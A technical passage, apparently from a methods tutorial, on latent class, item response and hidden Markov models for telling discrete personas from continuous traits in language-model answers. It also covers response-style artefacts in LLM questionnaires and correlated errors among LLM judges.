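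For five yes/no items, three unrestricted classes have 17 parameters and three points on a two-parameter trait have 13. The four extra parameters let the class profiles move off the line that the trait imposes. For example, in a battery about technology and tradition, one class might favour both, another oppose both, and a third favour technology but oppose tradition. The third class matches the first on the technology items and the second on the tradition items, so it has no single position between them.

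Profiles like these rule out a single scale, but two scales could produce them. In general, $K$ classes need at most $K - 1$ traits, because $K$ points span at most $K - 1$ dimensions. An analyst who finds four personas with crossing profiles could therefore describe the same table with three traits, and would again have to check whether the rows form clumps.

### How few classes can imitate a trait

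Lindsay, Clogg and Grego (1991) compared two ways to estimate item difficulties in the Rasch model. The first is a latent class version of the model, in which the trait takes a few values. The second is conditional likelihood, a standard method that removes the trait by comparing only rows with the same number of yeses. With $J$ yes/no items and at least $(J+1)/2$ classes, the probability that the two methods give the same estimates approaches 1 as the sample grows.

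The reason is how little a short battery can show about the trait. In the Rasch model, a row with $s$ yeses has probability

$$P(x) = e^{-\sum_j x_j \delta_j} \; E\!\left[\frac{e^{s\theta}}{\prod_j (1 + e^{\theta - \delta_j})}\right]$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $E$ is the average over the distribution of the trait. That average depends on the row only through $s$. There are $J + 1$ possible values of $s$, and because the row probabilities add up to 1, only $J$ of the averages are free. However large the sample, the table contains just those $J$ facts about the trait's distribution, and a few well-placed points can reproduce them all.

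On four items, the smooth beta distribution used earlier to represent a graded tendency (mean yes rate 0.69, correlation 0.48 between items) gives the same row probabilities as a mixture of three classes. In this mixture, about 60% of rows come from a class with a yes rate of 0.94, 32% from one with a yes rate of 0.41, and 8% from one that always says no. Collecting more conversations on these four items therefore cannot show whether they contain three personas or a continuum.

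Two classes on four items are easier to recognise. If $p$ is the yes probability of a run, four items determine the average of $(p - 0.9)^2(p - 0.2)^2$ over runs, because the expression contains no power of $p$ above the fourth. This average can't be negative, and it is zero only if every run has a yes probability of exactly 0.9 or 0.2. It is zero for classes A and B and 0.0065 for the beta distribution. No continuous trait can therefore match the two-class table exactly, although the gap is small and takes a large sample to establish.

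The same argument with more factors shows that distinguishing $K$ classes on a common scale from every continuous trait takes at least $2K$ yes/no items. Four personas that differ only in how readily they say yes would therefore need at least eight items. Five items are enough to generically identify four classes, but that result assumes the classes exist.

### Classes with a trait inside them

An analyst doesn't have to choose between classes and traits. A mixture item response model has both, and Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of methods for finding items that work differently in different groups, give its general form. In the notation used here, it is

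$$P(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \int \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_{jk}(x_j \mid \theta) \, f_k(\theta) \, d\theta$$

Each class has its own distribution of the trait, $f_k$, and may have its own item parameters inside $p_{jk}$. With one class, the model is an ordinary item response model. If every $f_k$ shrinks to a single point, the model becomes the latent class model.

If the classes share their item parameters and differ only in $f_k$, they are groups at different parts of one scale. If the item parameters differ too, two respondents with the same trait value can give different answers because they belong to different classes. A persona in a language model could plausibly vary in strength from one conversation to the next. A plain latent class model would tend to split such a persona into a strong version and a mild one, and giving the class its own trait avoids this split.

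The added flexibility creates an ambiguity that more data can't remove. A class may say yes more often because it has more of the trait or because the items are easier for it. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items. At the same trait value, the log-odds of a yes are higher in the second class than in the reference class by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who assumes that the fifth item works identically in both classes gets differences of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and a trait mean 0.8 higher in the second class. Both versions give every row the same probability, but items 4 and 5 differ between classes in the first version, and items 1 to 4 differ in the second.

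One remedy is to choose the version with the smallest sum of absolute item differences, which recovers the original description in this example. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), also by Wallin and Huang, includes a penalty on such differences when fitting ordered answer scales, and also lets the slopes differ between classes. The method assumes that most items work the same way in every class, and Wallin and Huang caution that the resulting classes need outside validation before anyone interprets them.

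Response styles are hard for this remedy to handle because they affect every item. Suppose the log-odds of a yes are higher by $c$ on every item in one class. If a yes always expresses the opinion that the battery measures, this class looks exactly like one that holds the opinion more strongly. If half the items are reverse-keyed, so that a no expresses the opinion, a response style and a stronger opinion give different tables. But the penalty still can't determine how to divide the difference between the trait mean and the item shifts. Leaving the trait mean alone requires a shift of $c$ on all $J$ items, and raising it by $c$ requires a shift of $2c$ on half of them, so the total is $Jc$ either way.

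Styles can also change the distribution of answers without changing their average. In the graded response example, if the thresholds lie at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead of −3, −1, 1 and 3, a respondent with a trait of 0 chooses each end of the scale with probability 0.35 and each option between them with probability of about 0.10. The average answer is still the middle one. A latent class model could separate these respondents from moderate ones on every item, although the two groups have the same opinion.

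Carelessness can produce a class too. The four-parameter model keeps the probability of a yes between a lower and an upper limit, however extreme the trait. In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) note earlier research showing that this model can be understood as a mixture with guessing and careless groups. They also warn that a "guessing" parameter may instead describe a lopsided curve. For repeated runs, how long the carelessness lasts matters most. Lapses that come and go from item to item only add noise, like the lapse rate of Abels and colleagues. A careless spell that lasts a whole conversation makes the answers in that conversation correlated, and it will appear as a class in a mixture fit.

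### Respondents who blend types

In a mixed-membership model, respondent $i$ has a share $g_{ik}$ of each type $k$. The shares add up to 1, and the respondent answers item $j$ with probabilities

$$P(x_{ij} \mid g_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{ik} \, p_{jk}(x_{ij})$$

In a mixed-membership model, each respondent behaves as if it drew a new type for every item, using its own weights. All but one of a respondent's weights would be 0 in a latent class model.

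With types A and B from the four-question example, a respondent whose share of A is $g$ says yes with probability $0.2 + 0.7g$. The average share must be 0.7 to keep the overall yes rate at 0.69, but the shares can be distributed around that average in different ways, and their distribution determines the rest of the table. If every respondent has a share of exactly 0.7, the answers are independent and the probability of four yeses is 0.227. If every share is 0 or 1, the model is the latent class model, any two answers have a correlation of 0.48, and the probability of four yeses is 0.460. If the shares follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 0.3, the correlation is 0.24 and the probability is 0.353.

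With only two types, the share $g$ is itself a continuous trait. This model blends the types' probabilities, while the two-parameter model blends their log-odds. A respondent halfway between types with yes rates of 0.9 and 0.2 says yes with probability 0.55 under the first model and 0.60 under the second. The gap is larger for yes rates of 0.98 and 0.50, where the halfway points are 0.74 and 0.875, so items that one type answers nearly always the same way are the most useful for telling the models apart. With three types, two shares can vary independently, so a single trait no longer suffices.

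Blending matters for language models because a conversation need not stay with one persona. If a model answers as A on some questions and as B on others, in proportions that differ between conversations, blended types describe its answers better than a mixture of classes does. Because of the equivalence Erosheva and colleagues proved, an analyst who fits only latent classes may see such blends as a growing number of small classes.

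### Working with answer probabilities directly

All these models treat the data as sampled answers. For some language models an analyst can read the probability of each answer instead, and Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, adapt the two-parameter model to use it. Let $\eta_{ij} = c_j\theta_i + \beta_j$ be the log-odds in the model, where $c_j$ is the slope and $\beta_j$ the intercept, and let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the analyst reads from the language model. The fit minimises

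$$\sum_{i,j} \left[\log(1 + e^{\eta_{ij}}) - q_{ij}\,\eta_{ij}\right]$$

If $q_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, each term is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a no or a yes. A reading of 0.839 counts as 0.839 of a yes, and its term is smallest when the model's predicted probability is 0.839. The sum isn't a true likelihood for fractional readings, but it gives the right estimates if readings and sampled answers have the same expected value. That condition can fail because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, the probability of an answer token under one prompt need not equal the chance that a reasoning model ends with that answer under another.

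The method was designed for test scores, where $\theta$ is a model's ability. It puts models that expose their probabilities and models that only return answers on one scale, and it was applied to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. In simulations, adding respondents with probability readings improved the item estimates more than adding respondents with right/wrong answers. Adding noisy right/wrong answers to precise readings sometimes made the estimates worse. In any battery, querying the same fixed model again can reduce noise but does not add another independent respondent to the scale that compares models.

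In conversations, probability readings could show the difference between classes and continua more directly than sampled answers do. The analyst could let each conversation run until the persona has settled, then read the probability of a yes to each question in a separate branch. If the classes are A and B, every reading will be 0.9 or 0.2, whereas a graded tendency will give readings across the whole range. The analyst would not need a large battery of questions to tell the two apart.

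A reading between 0.2 and 0.9 is harder to interpret. It may mean that the conversation has not yet settled which persona applies, as after one answer in the four-question example, or that the conversation blends A and B. Continuing the conversation distinguishes the two cases, because an undecided model's readings will move towards 0.9 or 0.2 and a stable blend's will stay in between.

A single answer probability can also describe either a group of test takers or one individual. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) analyzed the answer probabilities of 18 models under both readings. They treated a probability of 0.69 first as the share of a group of test takers who answer correctly, then as the chance that one test taker of average ability does. The match with human results was weak under both readings,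 and for some fourth-grade history questions the models were more confident when the question was harder. Because both analyses used the same probabilities, they could not show which reading was right.

### Response style across 56 models

Response style is more than a theoretical worry for language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open-weight and 10 proprietary, and compared them with large human samples. They write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

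$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" on a neuroticism scale, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, such as "I keep my cool". The response style $b_i$, which they call response bias, moves the respondent's answers up or down whatever the item is about.

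On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a style of +0.8 averages 4.8 on forward-keyed items and 2.8 on reverse-keyed ones. Adding half the difference between these averages to the midpoint of 3 gives the trait, and subtracting the midpoint from their mean gives the style. On forward-keyed items alone, this respondent would have the same average as one with a trait of 4.8 and a style of 0.

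Across respondents, the covariance between the forward and reverse averages is the variance of the style minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in style. If both averages contain little noise, the style's share of the sum of the two variances is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

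Meyer and colleagues measured personality with a 300-item inventory in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Each model answered every item in a fresh context at a temperature of zero. The human sample had 20,993 people.

| Trait | Correlation, 56 models | Correlation, people | Style's share, models | Style's share, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 | 87% | 14% |
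| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 | 82% | 13% |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 | 90% | 13% |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 | 81% | 16% |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 | 84% | 9% |

The shares are proportions of the variance due to trait and style together, excluding noise. A shared personality is not the whole explanation for a high style share, although it could produce one by leaving only style to vary. The models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, where a model agrees about as much with the forward-keyed items as with their opposites.

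Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, so the result doesn't depend on these extreme cases. Larger open models were only slightly less affected than smaller ones, and the relation with size was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which included Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had weaker styles, but these were still stronger than the average person's. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about that group.

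The style also differs in direction, with some models leaning towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. This matters for classes because opposite leanings would separate the models into groups, whereas a habit of agreeing that all models shared equally would only change the average answers.

Meyer and colleagues then extended the comparison to 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about risk, with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. Across models, the average correlation between a scale's items was 0.61 when almost all the items were keyed in the same direction and near zero when the keying was balanced. The proportion of reverse-keyed items predicted this average correlation with $r = -0.95$ in models, compared with −0.41 in people. The pattern held in all ten prompt variations, including those that showed earlier items and those that flipped the order of the options.

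An average correlation of 0.61 between items is higher than the 0.48 in the four-question example, so fitting a latent-class model to such a battery, with language models as rows, would probably produce one class with high answers and one with low answers. Both classes would have clear profiles and high posterior memberships. If an analyst named them "anxious" and "calm" after the scale, the names would describe a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

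### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, reached a related result with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. They sent each item in its own request at temperature 1, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the second for 12.0%. If the questionnaires had measured 45 unrelated properties, the first component would have been far smaller.

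They interpret the component partly as willingness to claim experiences, because models that score high on it tend to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life. When the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human, the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%, as expected if the models had disagreed about whether such statements apply to an AI. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis also scored 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life were positively associated with the component, and socially desirable items had a larger negative association. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, so much of the component remains unexplained.

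A habit of agreeing may explain part of the remainder. Of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations with the component, seven come from the BIS/BAS scales, which usually number their options from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, models that score high on the component agreed with those seven items as well as with the ten items at the positive end. Agreement can't be the only explanation, because these models tended to disagree with an item about staying calm when things go badly. Still, the analysis has no term for response style like the $b_i$ of Meyer and colleagues, and each questionnaire's score comes from its own main dimension of variation, which in many cases could be a style.

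The developer alone doesn't determine a model's score on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. A latent class analysis of these 50 models might find one group that answers as an AI without experiences and another that answers as a person would. The scores could equally well lie along a continuum, and a large first component is compatible with either pattern.

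### From differences between models to differences between runs

Both studies have one row per model, so they do not show that the runs of a single model differ in style. A model that leans towards agreement by the same amount in every conversation will have a higher yes rate on every item, but its answers to different items will be uncorrelated, so there will be only one class. A style can create classes within a model only if it varies from run to run.

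Meyer and colleagues could not see such variation because they had only one answer from each model to each item, at a temperature of zero. Plisiecki and colleagues have a little evidence from three items that appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of 139 valid pairs, so single answers vary between runs. But each answer came from a separate call, so we cannot tell whether the variation was shared across items.

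Meyer and colleagues' equation needs no change for this purpose, since $i$ can stand for a conversation. In a yes/no battery, the sign of the correlation between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item also separates a style of answering from an opinion. Suppose the last two of the four questions are reverse-keyed. If A and B are styles of agreeing and disagreeing, their yes rates remain 0.9 and 0.2 on all four items, and the correlation between the first item and the third is +0.48. If A and B hold opposite opinions, A might say yes to the reverse-keyed items with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.8, and the correlation becomes −0.48.

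When the model answers the whole battery in each conversation, a positive correlation between runs would still have two possible causes. The run may have a lasting tendency to agree, or each yes may make the next one more likely, as Armstrong found in the smallest Qwen3 model. Neither the response style nor the carry-over depends on keying, so balanced keying can separate an opinion from both but can't separate the two from each other.

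## Testing independence within a class

Local independence fails when something other than the class links a respondent's answers. The fitted classes then absorb the leftover correlation, so the weights, profiles and number of classes can be wrong. Oberski, Kollenburg and Vermunt (2013) warn in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of three methods to detect local dependence* that the resulting bias may be severe. The risk is greater for language models than for most surveys, because a model conditions each answer on the text of its earlier answers.

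### Comparing observed and expected pairs

The usual test takes the items two at a time.

1. Fit the model with $K$ classes.
2. For items $j$ and $l$, compute how many rows should show answer $a$ on one and $b$ on the other:

$$E_{ab} = N \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_{jk}(a) \, p_{lk}(b)$$

3. Count how many rows do show that pair, $O_{ab}$.
4. Add up $(O_{ab} - E_{ab})^2 / E_{ab}$ over all pairs of answers, and divide by the degrees of freedom, which is 1 for two yes/no items. The result is the bivariate residual.

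The 100 conversations from the EM example give this table for items 1 and 2:

| Answers to items 1 and 2 | Observed | Expected with one class | Expected with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 59 | 47.6 | 59.0 |
| Yes, no | 10 | 21.4 | 10.0 |
| No, yes | 10 | 21.4 | 10.0 |
| No, no | 21 | 9.6 | 21.0 |

With one class, the observed count in every cell differs from the expected count by 11.4, and the residual is 11.4² × (1/47.6 + 2/21.4 + 1/9.6) = 28.4. By chance alone, the residual would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. With two classes, the residual is nearly zero.

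*Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory* (Chen and Thissen, 1997) proposes the same comparison for models with a continuous trait, where the expected counts come from averaging over the trait instead of summing over classes. Its $X^2$ uses the formula in step 4, and its $G^2$ is $2\sum O_{ab} \ln(O_{ab}/E_{ab})$, which comes to 27.7 for the one-class column. In the paper's simulations with independent items, both statistics closely followed a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Bivariate residuals in a latent class model are not guaranteed to follow this distribution, because the classes were fitted to the same pairs. A parametric bootstrap is safer. The analyst simulates many tables from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and compares the real residual with the simulated ones.

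Yen's Q3, named after the psychometrician Wendy Yen, is the correlation between two items' residuals across respondents. A residual is the answer, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, minus the fitted probability of a yes for that respondent. In the four-question example, a row of yes, yes, no, no has a 0.42 probability of belonging to class A, so its fitted probability of a yes is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.42 ≈ 0.5 and the residuals are about +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. An excess of such rows raises Q3 for items 1 and 2 and lowers it for items 1 and 3.

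Q3 tends to be negative even when items are independent, because each respondent's answers helped to set its own fitted probabilities. In the four-question example, Q3 is −0.15 for every pair, even though the model is exactly right. Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a help page for Rasch software, gives Yen's suggested correction, which adds 1/(L − 1) for a test of L items. With four items that would add 0.33, which is too much for this example. No single cut-off works for every battery, so the analyst should compare each pair's Q3 with the average over all pairs or with values from simulated tables.

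The residual for a pair of items grows with the number of rows as well as with the strength of the link between the items, so a large residual doesn't show how strong the link is. Oberski and Vermunt (2018), in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment*, estimate the size and direction of the link directly. They applied the measure to US Census estimates of Hispanic ethnicity and to medical experts' ratings of x-rays.

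### What links answers in a language model

Several mechanisms can link a model's answers within one persona, and they leave different traces.

| Cause | Where the leftover correlation appears |
|---|---|
| Repetition of earlier answers in the context | Between neighbouring positions, fading with distance, whatever the items are about |
| Consistency with earlier answers | Between items on the same subject, in the direction that keeps the answers compatible |
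| Near-duplicate items | In one pair, however far apart the two items stand |
| Option position | If the pull towards one slot varies between conversations, positive where yes is in the same slot and negative where it is in opposite slots |
| Runs of refusals | Between refusals, from the first one onwards |
| Change of persona partway | Among the early items and among the late ones, but weaker across the break |

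Two items worded in opposite directions can distinguish repetition from consistency, since repetition favours the same answer to both and consistency favours one yes and one no. Asking each item in a separate branch of the conversation removes both effects, but near-duplicate items stay correlated because the model interprets them in the same way.

### One persona that copies itself

In the carry-over example, one persona with a yes rate of 0.69 repeated its previous answer with probability 0.48. Fitting a latent-class model to such answers can produce a class that does not exist. Under copying, the correlation between two answers $d$ positions apart is $0.48^d$ (0.48, 0.23 and 0.11 in a four-item battery), but under classes A and B it is 0.48 at every distance.

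Fitting two latent classes to the copied answers while ignoring order gives one class with a weight of 0.63 and yes rates of 0.85, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.85, and another with a weight of 0.37 and yes rates of 0.42, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.42. These look like an agreeable persona and a sceptical one. If 100 conversations showed each row exactly as often as the copying rule predicts, the second class would raise the log-likelihood by about 26 for five extra parameters, which is very strong support for a second persona even though there isn't one.

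| Items | Correlation from copying | Correlation in the two-class fit | Residual, 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | under 0.1 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

None of the residuals reaches 3.84, and the largest would need about 140 conversations to do so. The problem is detectable with fewer conversations when complete answer patterns are compared. The pattern yes, yes, no, no and its mirror image should together appear in 12 of the 100 conversations, but the two-class fit predicts 4.4. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the complete table is 14.7 on six degrees of freedom, just above the 5% point of 12.6. Figures from a real sample would vary around these values.

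Randomising the item order but leaving the recorded positions out of the analysis makes the false class harder to detect, because the misfit per conversation falls to about a ninth of its value under a fixed order.

### Exchangeability

Under a mixture of personas, the order of the questions makes no difference. Each class contributes a product of answer probabilities, and a product is the same in any order. When every answer comes from the same question, or from questions with identical profiles, this property is exchangeability. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if

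$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_J) = P(x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(J)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$ and every length $J$. A mixture of A and B must therefore produce yes, yes, no, no exactly as often as yes, no, yes, no. Under the copying rule the first is 9.3 times as common.

Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that an infinite exchangeable sequence must be a mixture of independent sequences, as if something drew a type at the start and then answered independently. His theorem doesn't limit the number of types, so answers that come from a graded tendency are exchangeable too. The theorem doesn't hold for every finite sequence. If a model gives exactly one yes in every pair of answers, in random order, the two answers are exchangeable, but no mixture of personas could produce their negative correlation.

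To use this on a battery, the analyst asks the items in several orders and checks whether each row keeps the same probability. Asking them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 exposes the copying rule, because the correlation between items 1 and 2 falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Reversing the order doesn't expose it, because the rule gives every row the same probability forwards and backwards.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models on a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property:

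$$P(x_{n+1} = z \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = z \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

After $n$ outcomes, the model's prediction for the next one must equal its prediction for any later one, once the later prediction is averaged over the outcomes that might come in between. Otherwise the model's predictions shift, on average, as it generates data that contain no new information.

In their simplest experiment, a prompt listed 50 outcomes of a coin with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the model continued the list for 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average outcome stayed the same along the continuation, and whether an outcome was as strongly related to one much later in the list as to the next one. The second check is the distance comparison from the copying example, which copying fails because 0.23 is less than 0.48. They compared the results with the range that a simple Bayesian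 model would produce.

Most models stayed within the range over 25 steps, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 steps. In an experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on lists of patients' symptoms and diseases. The models, which also included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long continuation. Occasional errors may therefore partly explain the failures over long continuations, but the failures over short ones are harder to explain that way.

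Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order changes the predictions and measure how much accuracy is lost as a result. They compared Qwen2.5 models with the ideal Bayesian prediction for coin-like sequences, after blending 1% of a uniform guess into the models' probabilities. With 256 earlier outcomes in the prompt, the loss relative to the ideal was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. They trace the order effects to positional encoding, which represents each word's position. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that behaviour was closer to Bayesian when the labels in the prompt were permuted.

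A small average loss is weak evidence that a fit has the right number of personas. In the copying example, the two-class fit is only about 0.03 bits per answer worse than the true rule, but it includes a persona that doesn't exist.

Multiple-choice questions gave a more mixed result. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row. The average answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled, and starting the list with five answers from separate calls removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't establish it. The copying rule illustrates this, since its yes rate is 0.69 at every position. The instruction to repeat also lowered accuracy on a commonsense benchmark to 50%, from 78% for direct questions, though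 starting with the five separate answers restored it to 78%. An analyst who repeats an item within a conversation to measure noise may partly be measuring the effect of repetition.

Answers in one row can also depend on the rows generated before it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies Falck and colleagues' argument to simulated survey respondents, whose answers should not depend on the order in which the model generated them. If a model generates many respondents in one long conversation, the rows may be dependent. If they are, the table holds less information than the same number of independent rows would.

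### Models that allow dependence

When two items are associated in a way the classes don't explain, the analyst can add a direct effect to the model. Within each class, a yes to item $j$ then raises the log-odds of a yes to item $l$ by $\lambda_{jl}$. For the copied answers, one class with a direct effect between each pair of neighbours fits perfectly with seven parameters, while the two independent classes use nine and still don't fit. A yes to one item raises the log-odds of a yes to its neighbour by an estimated 2.2.

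Andrich and Kreiner, in *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, express a carry-over effect as a shift in the difficulty of the second item, which is easier to interpret than an interaction weight. If the item order varies between conversations, carry-over affects whichever items are next to each other rather than a fixed pair.

Tuerlinckx and De Boeck's *Modeling Local Item Dependencies in Item Response Theory* applied models of this kind to a questionnaire in Polish, which the respondents could not understand. Because they could not respond to the content, any link between their answers had to come from the answering process. Meaningless yes/no items could serve the same purpose for a language model, although it may well refuse to answer them.

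Near-duplicates are easier to handle as a block. The analyst merges two yes/no items into one item with four possible answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) and assumes independence only between blocks. Each merged pair adds one parameter per class. Merging also leaves fewer separate items, which can make the classes unidentifiable in a short battery.

For a persona that changes partway through a conversation, the natural extension is a hidden Markov model. Each answer has its own hidden class $z_j$, and the class can change between answers:

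$$P(x) = \sum_{z_1, \ldots, z_J} w_{z_1} \, p_{1 z_1}(x_1) \prod_{j=2}^{J} T_{z_{j-1} z_j} \, p_{j z_j}(x_j)$$

Here $T_{kl}$ is the probability of moving from class $k$ to class $l$ between one item and the next. If classes never change, this is the latent class model. If the model draws a new class from the same weights before every item, the answers are independent, as they would be in separate calls. Most of the interesting cases fall between these two. If A and B keep their weights but the model redraws the persona with probability 0.1 before each new item, answers one, two and three items apart have correlations of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.35.

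An analyst who fits a hidden Markov model can still mistake copying for personas. The model reproduces the copying rule exactly with one state that always gives yes, for 6.2 answers in a row on average, and another that always gives no, for 2.8. These states are just the previous answer. The correlations between answers help to distinguish copying from switching personas. Under copying, they start at 0.48 and are multiplied by 0.48 with each further step, whereas under switching personas they start at 0.43 and are multiplied by 0.9. If copying and switching both occur, the analyst needs a longer battery and a model with both hidden states and direct effects.

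### The same assumption in judge panels

The clearest evidence that language models violate this kind of independence comes from panels of models that grade text. The Dawid-Skene model, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates, is a latent class model that can be applied to these panels. Each row is a text to be graded, each column is a judge, and the hidden class is the true label. A judge's item profile describes how often it gives each verdict for each true label. EM estimates the true labels and the profiles from the verdicts alone, assuming that judges make their errors independently given the true label.

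Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked that assumption on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that each had labels from 100 people. The majority label served as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of votes:

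$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%. Dawid-Skene reached 70.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% under independence. Part of the shared error may come from pairs on which people also disagree, but on the pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

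Posterior memberships in a persona analysis are overconfident for the same reason. In the four-question example, four yes answers give class A a probability of 0.999 only if the answers are independent within each class. By the same formula, ten items with a leftover correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as 3.6 independent items.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on choices between two responses. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that these numbers describe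 the variance of the average error rate and don't predict majority-vote accuracy. They also show that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can lower the average correlation while making the majority less reliable. Similarly, a small average residual over all pairs can hide a block of pairs with large residuals.

If the analyst knows a shared cause, the model can include it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) models the log-odds of a judge's verdict as the sum of the item's appeal to the whole panel, the judge's own leaning and the effect of conditions such as swapping the order of the two responses. On five benchmarks, a risk score built from this model identified wrong majority decisions better than the uncertainty from Dawid-Skene did. However, the item's appeal is still the panel's consensus, so it includes any mistake that all the judges share.

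If judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, the votes alone cannot determine how common a label is. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Suppose the votes have the observed distribution among both truly positive and truly negative items. Then every share of positives from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. Assuming only that positives tend to receive at least as many yes votes as negatives doesn't help, because identical distributions satisfy that too.

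Outside information narrows the range. If the average share of yes votes is at least $a$ for true positives, and the average share of no votes is at least $b$ for true negatives, then an overall yes rate of $\bar w$ puts the share of positives $\theta$ between these limits:

$$\frac{\bar w + b - 1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{\bar w}{a}$$

With the figures from the four-question example, $\bar w = 0.69$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, the weight of A lies between 0.61 and 0.77, however strongly the answers depend on one another. Assuming local independence would narrow this range to a single value, 0.70.

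## Choosing the number of classes

The EM algorithm needs the number of classes, $K$, before it starts, and an analyst can't choose $K$ by log-likelihood alone. A model with $K$ classes contains the model with $K-1$ as a special case, so its best fit is never worse. An analyst who kept adding classes while the fit improved would stop only when the model reproduced the whole table. Every method for choosing $K$ therefore weighs the improvement in fit against something else, such as a penalty for each parameter or the improvement expected by chance alone.

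### Information criteria

Let $\ell$ be the highest log-likelihood the analyst found, $d$ the number of free parameters and $N$ the number of rows. Four common criteria, all of which favour the model with the lowest value, are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2d \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ell + d \ln N$$

$$\text{aBIC} = -2\ell + d \ln\frac{N+2}{24} \qquad \text{ICL} = \text{BIC} - 2\sum_i \sum_k r_{ik} \ln r_{ik}$$

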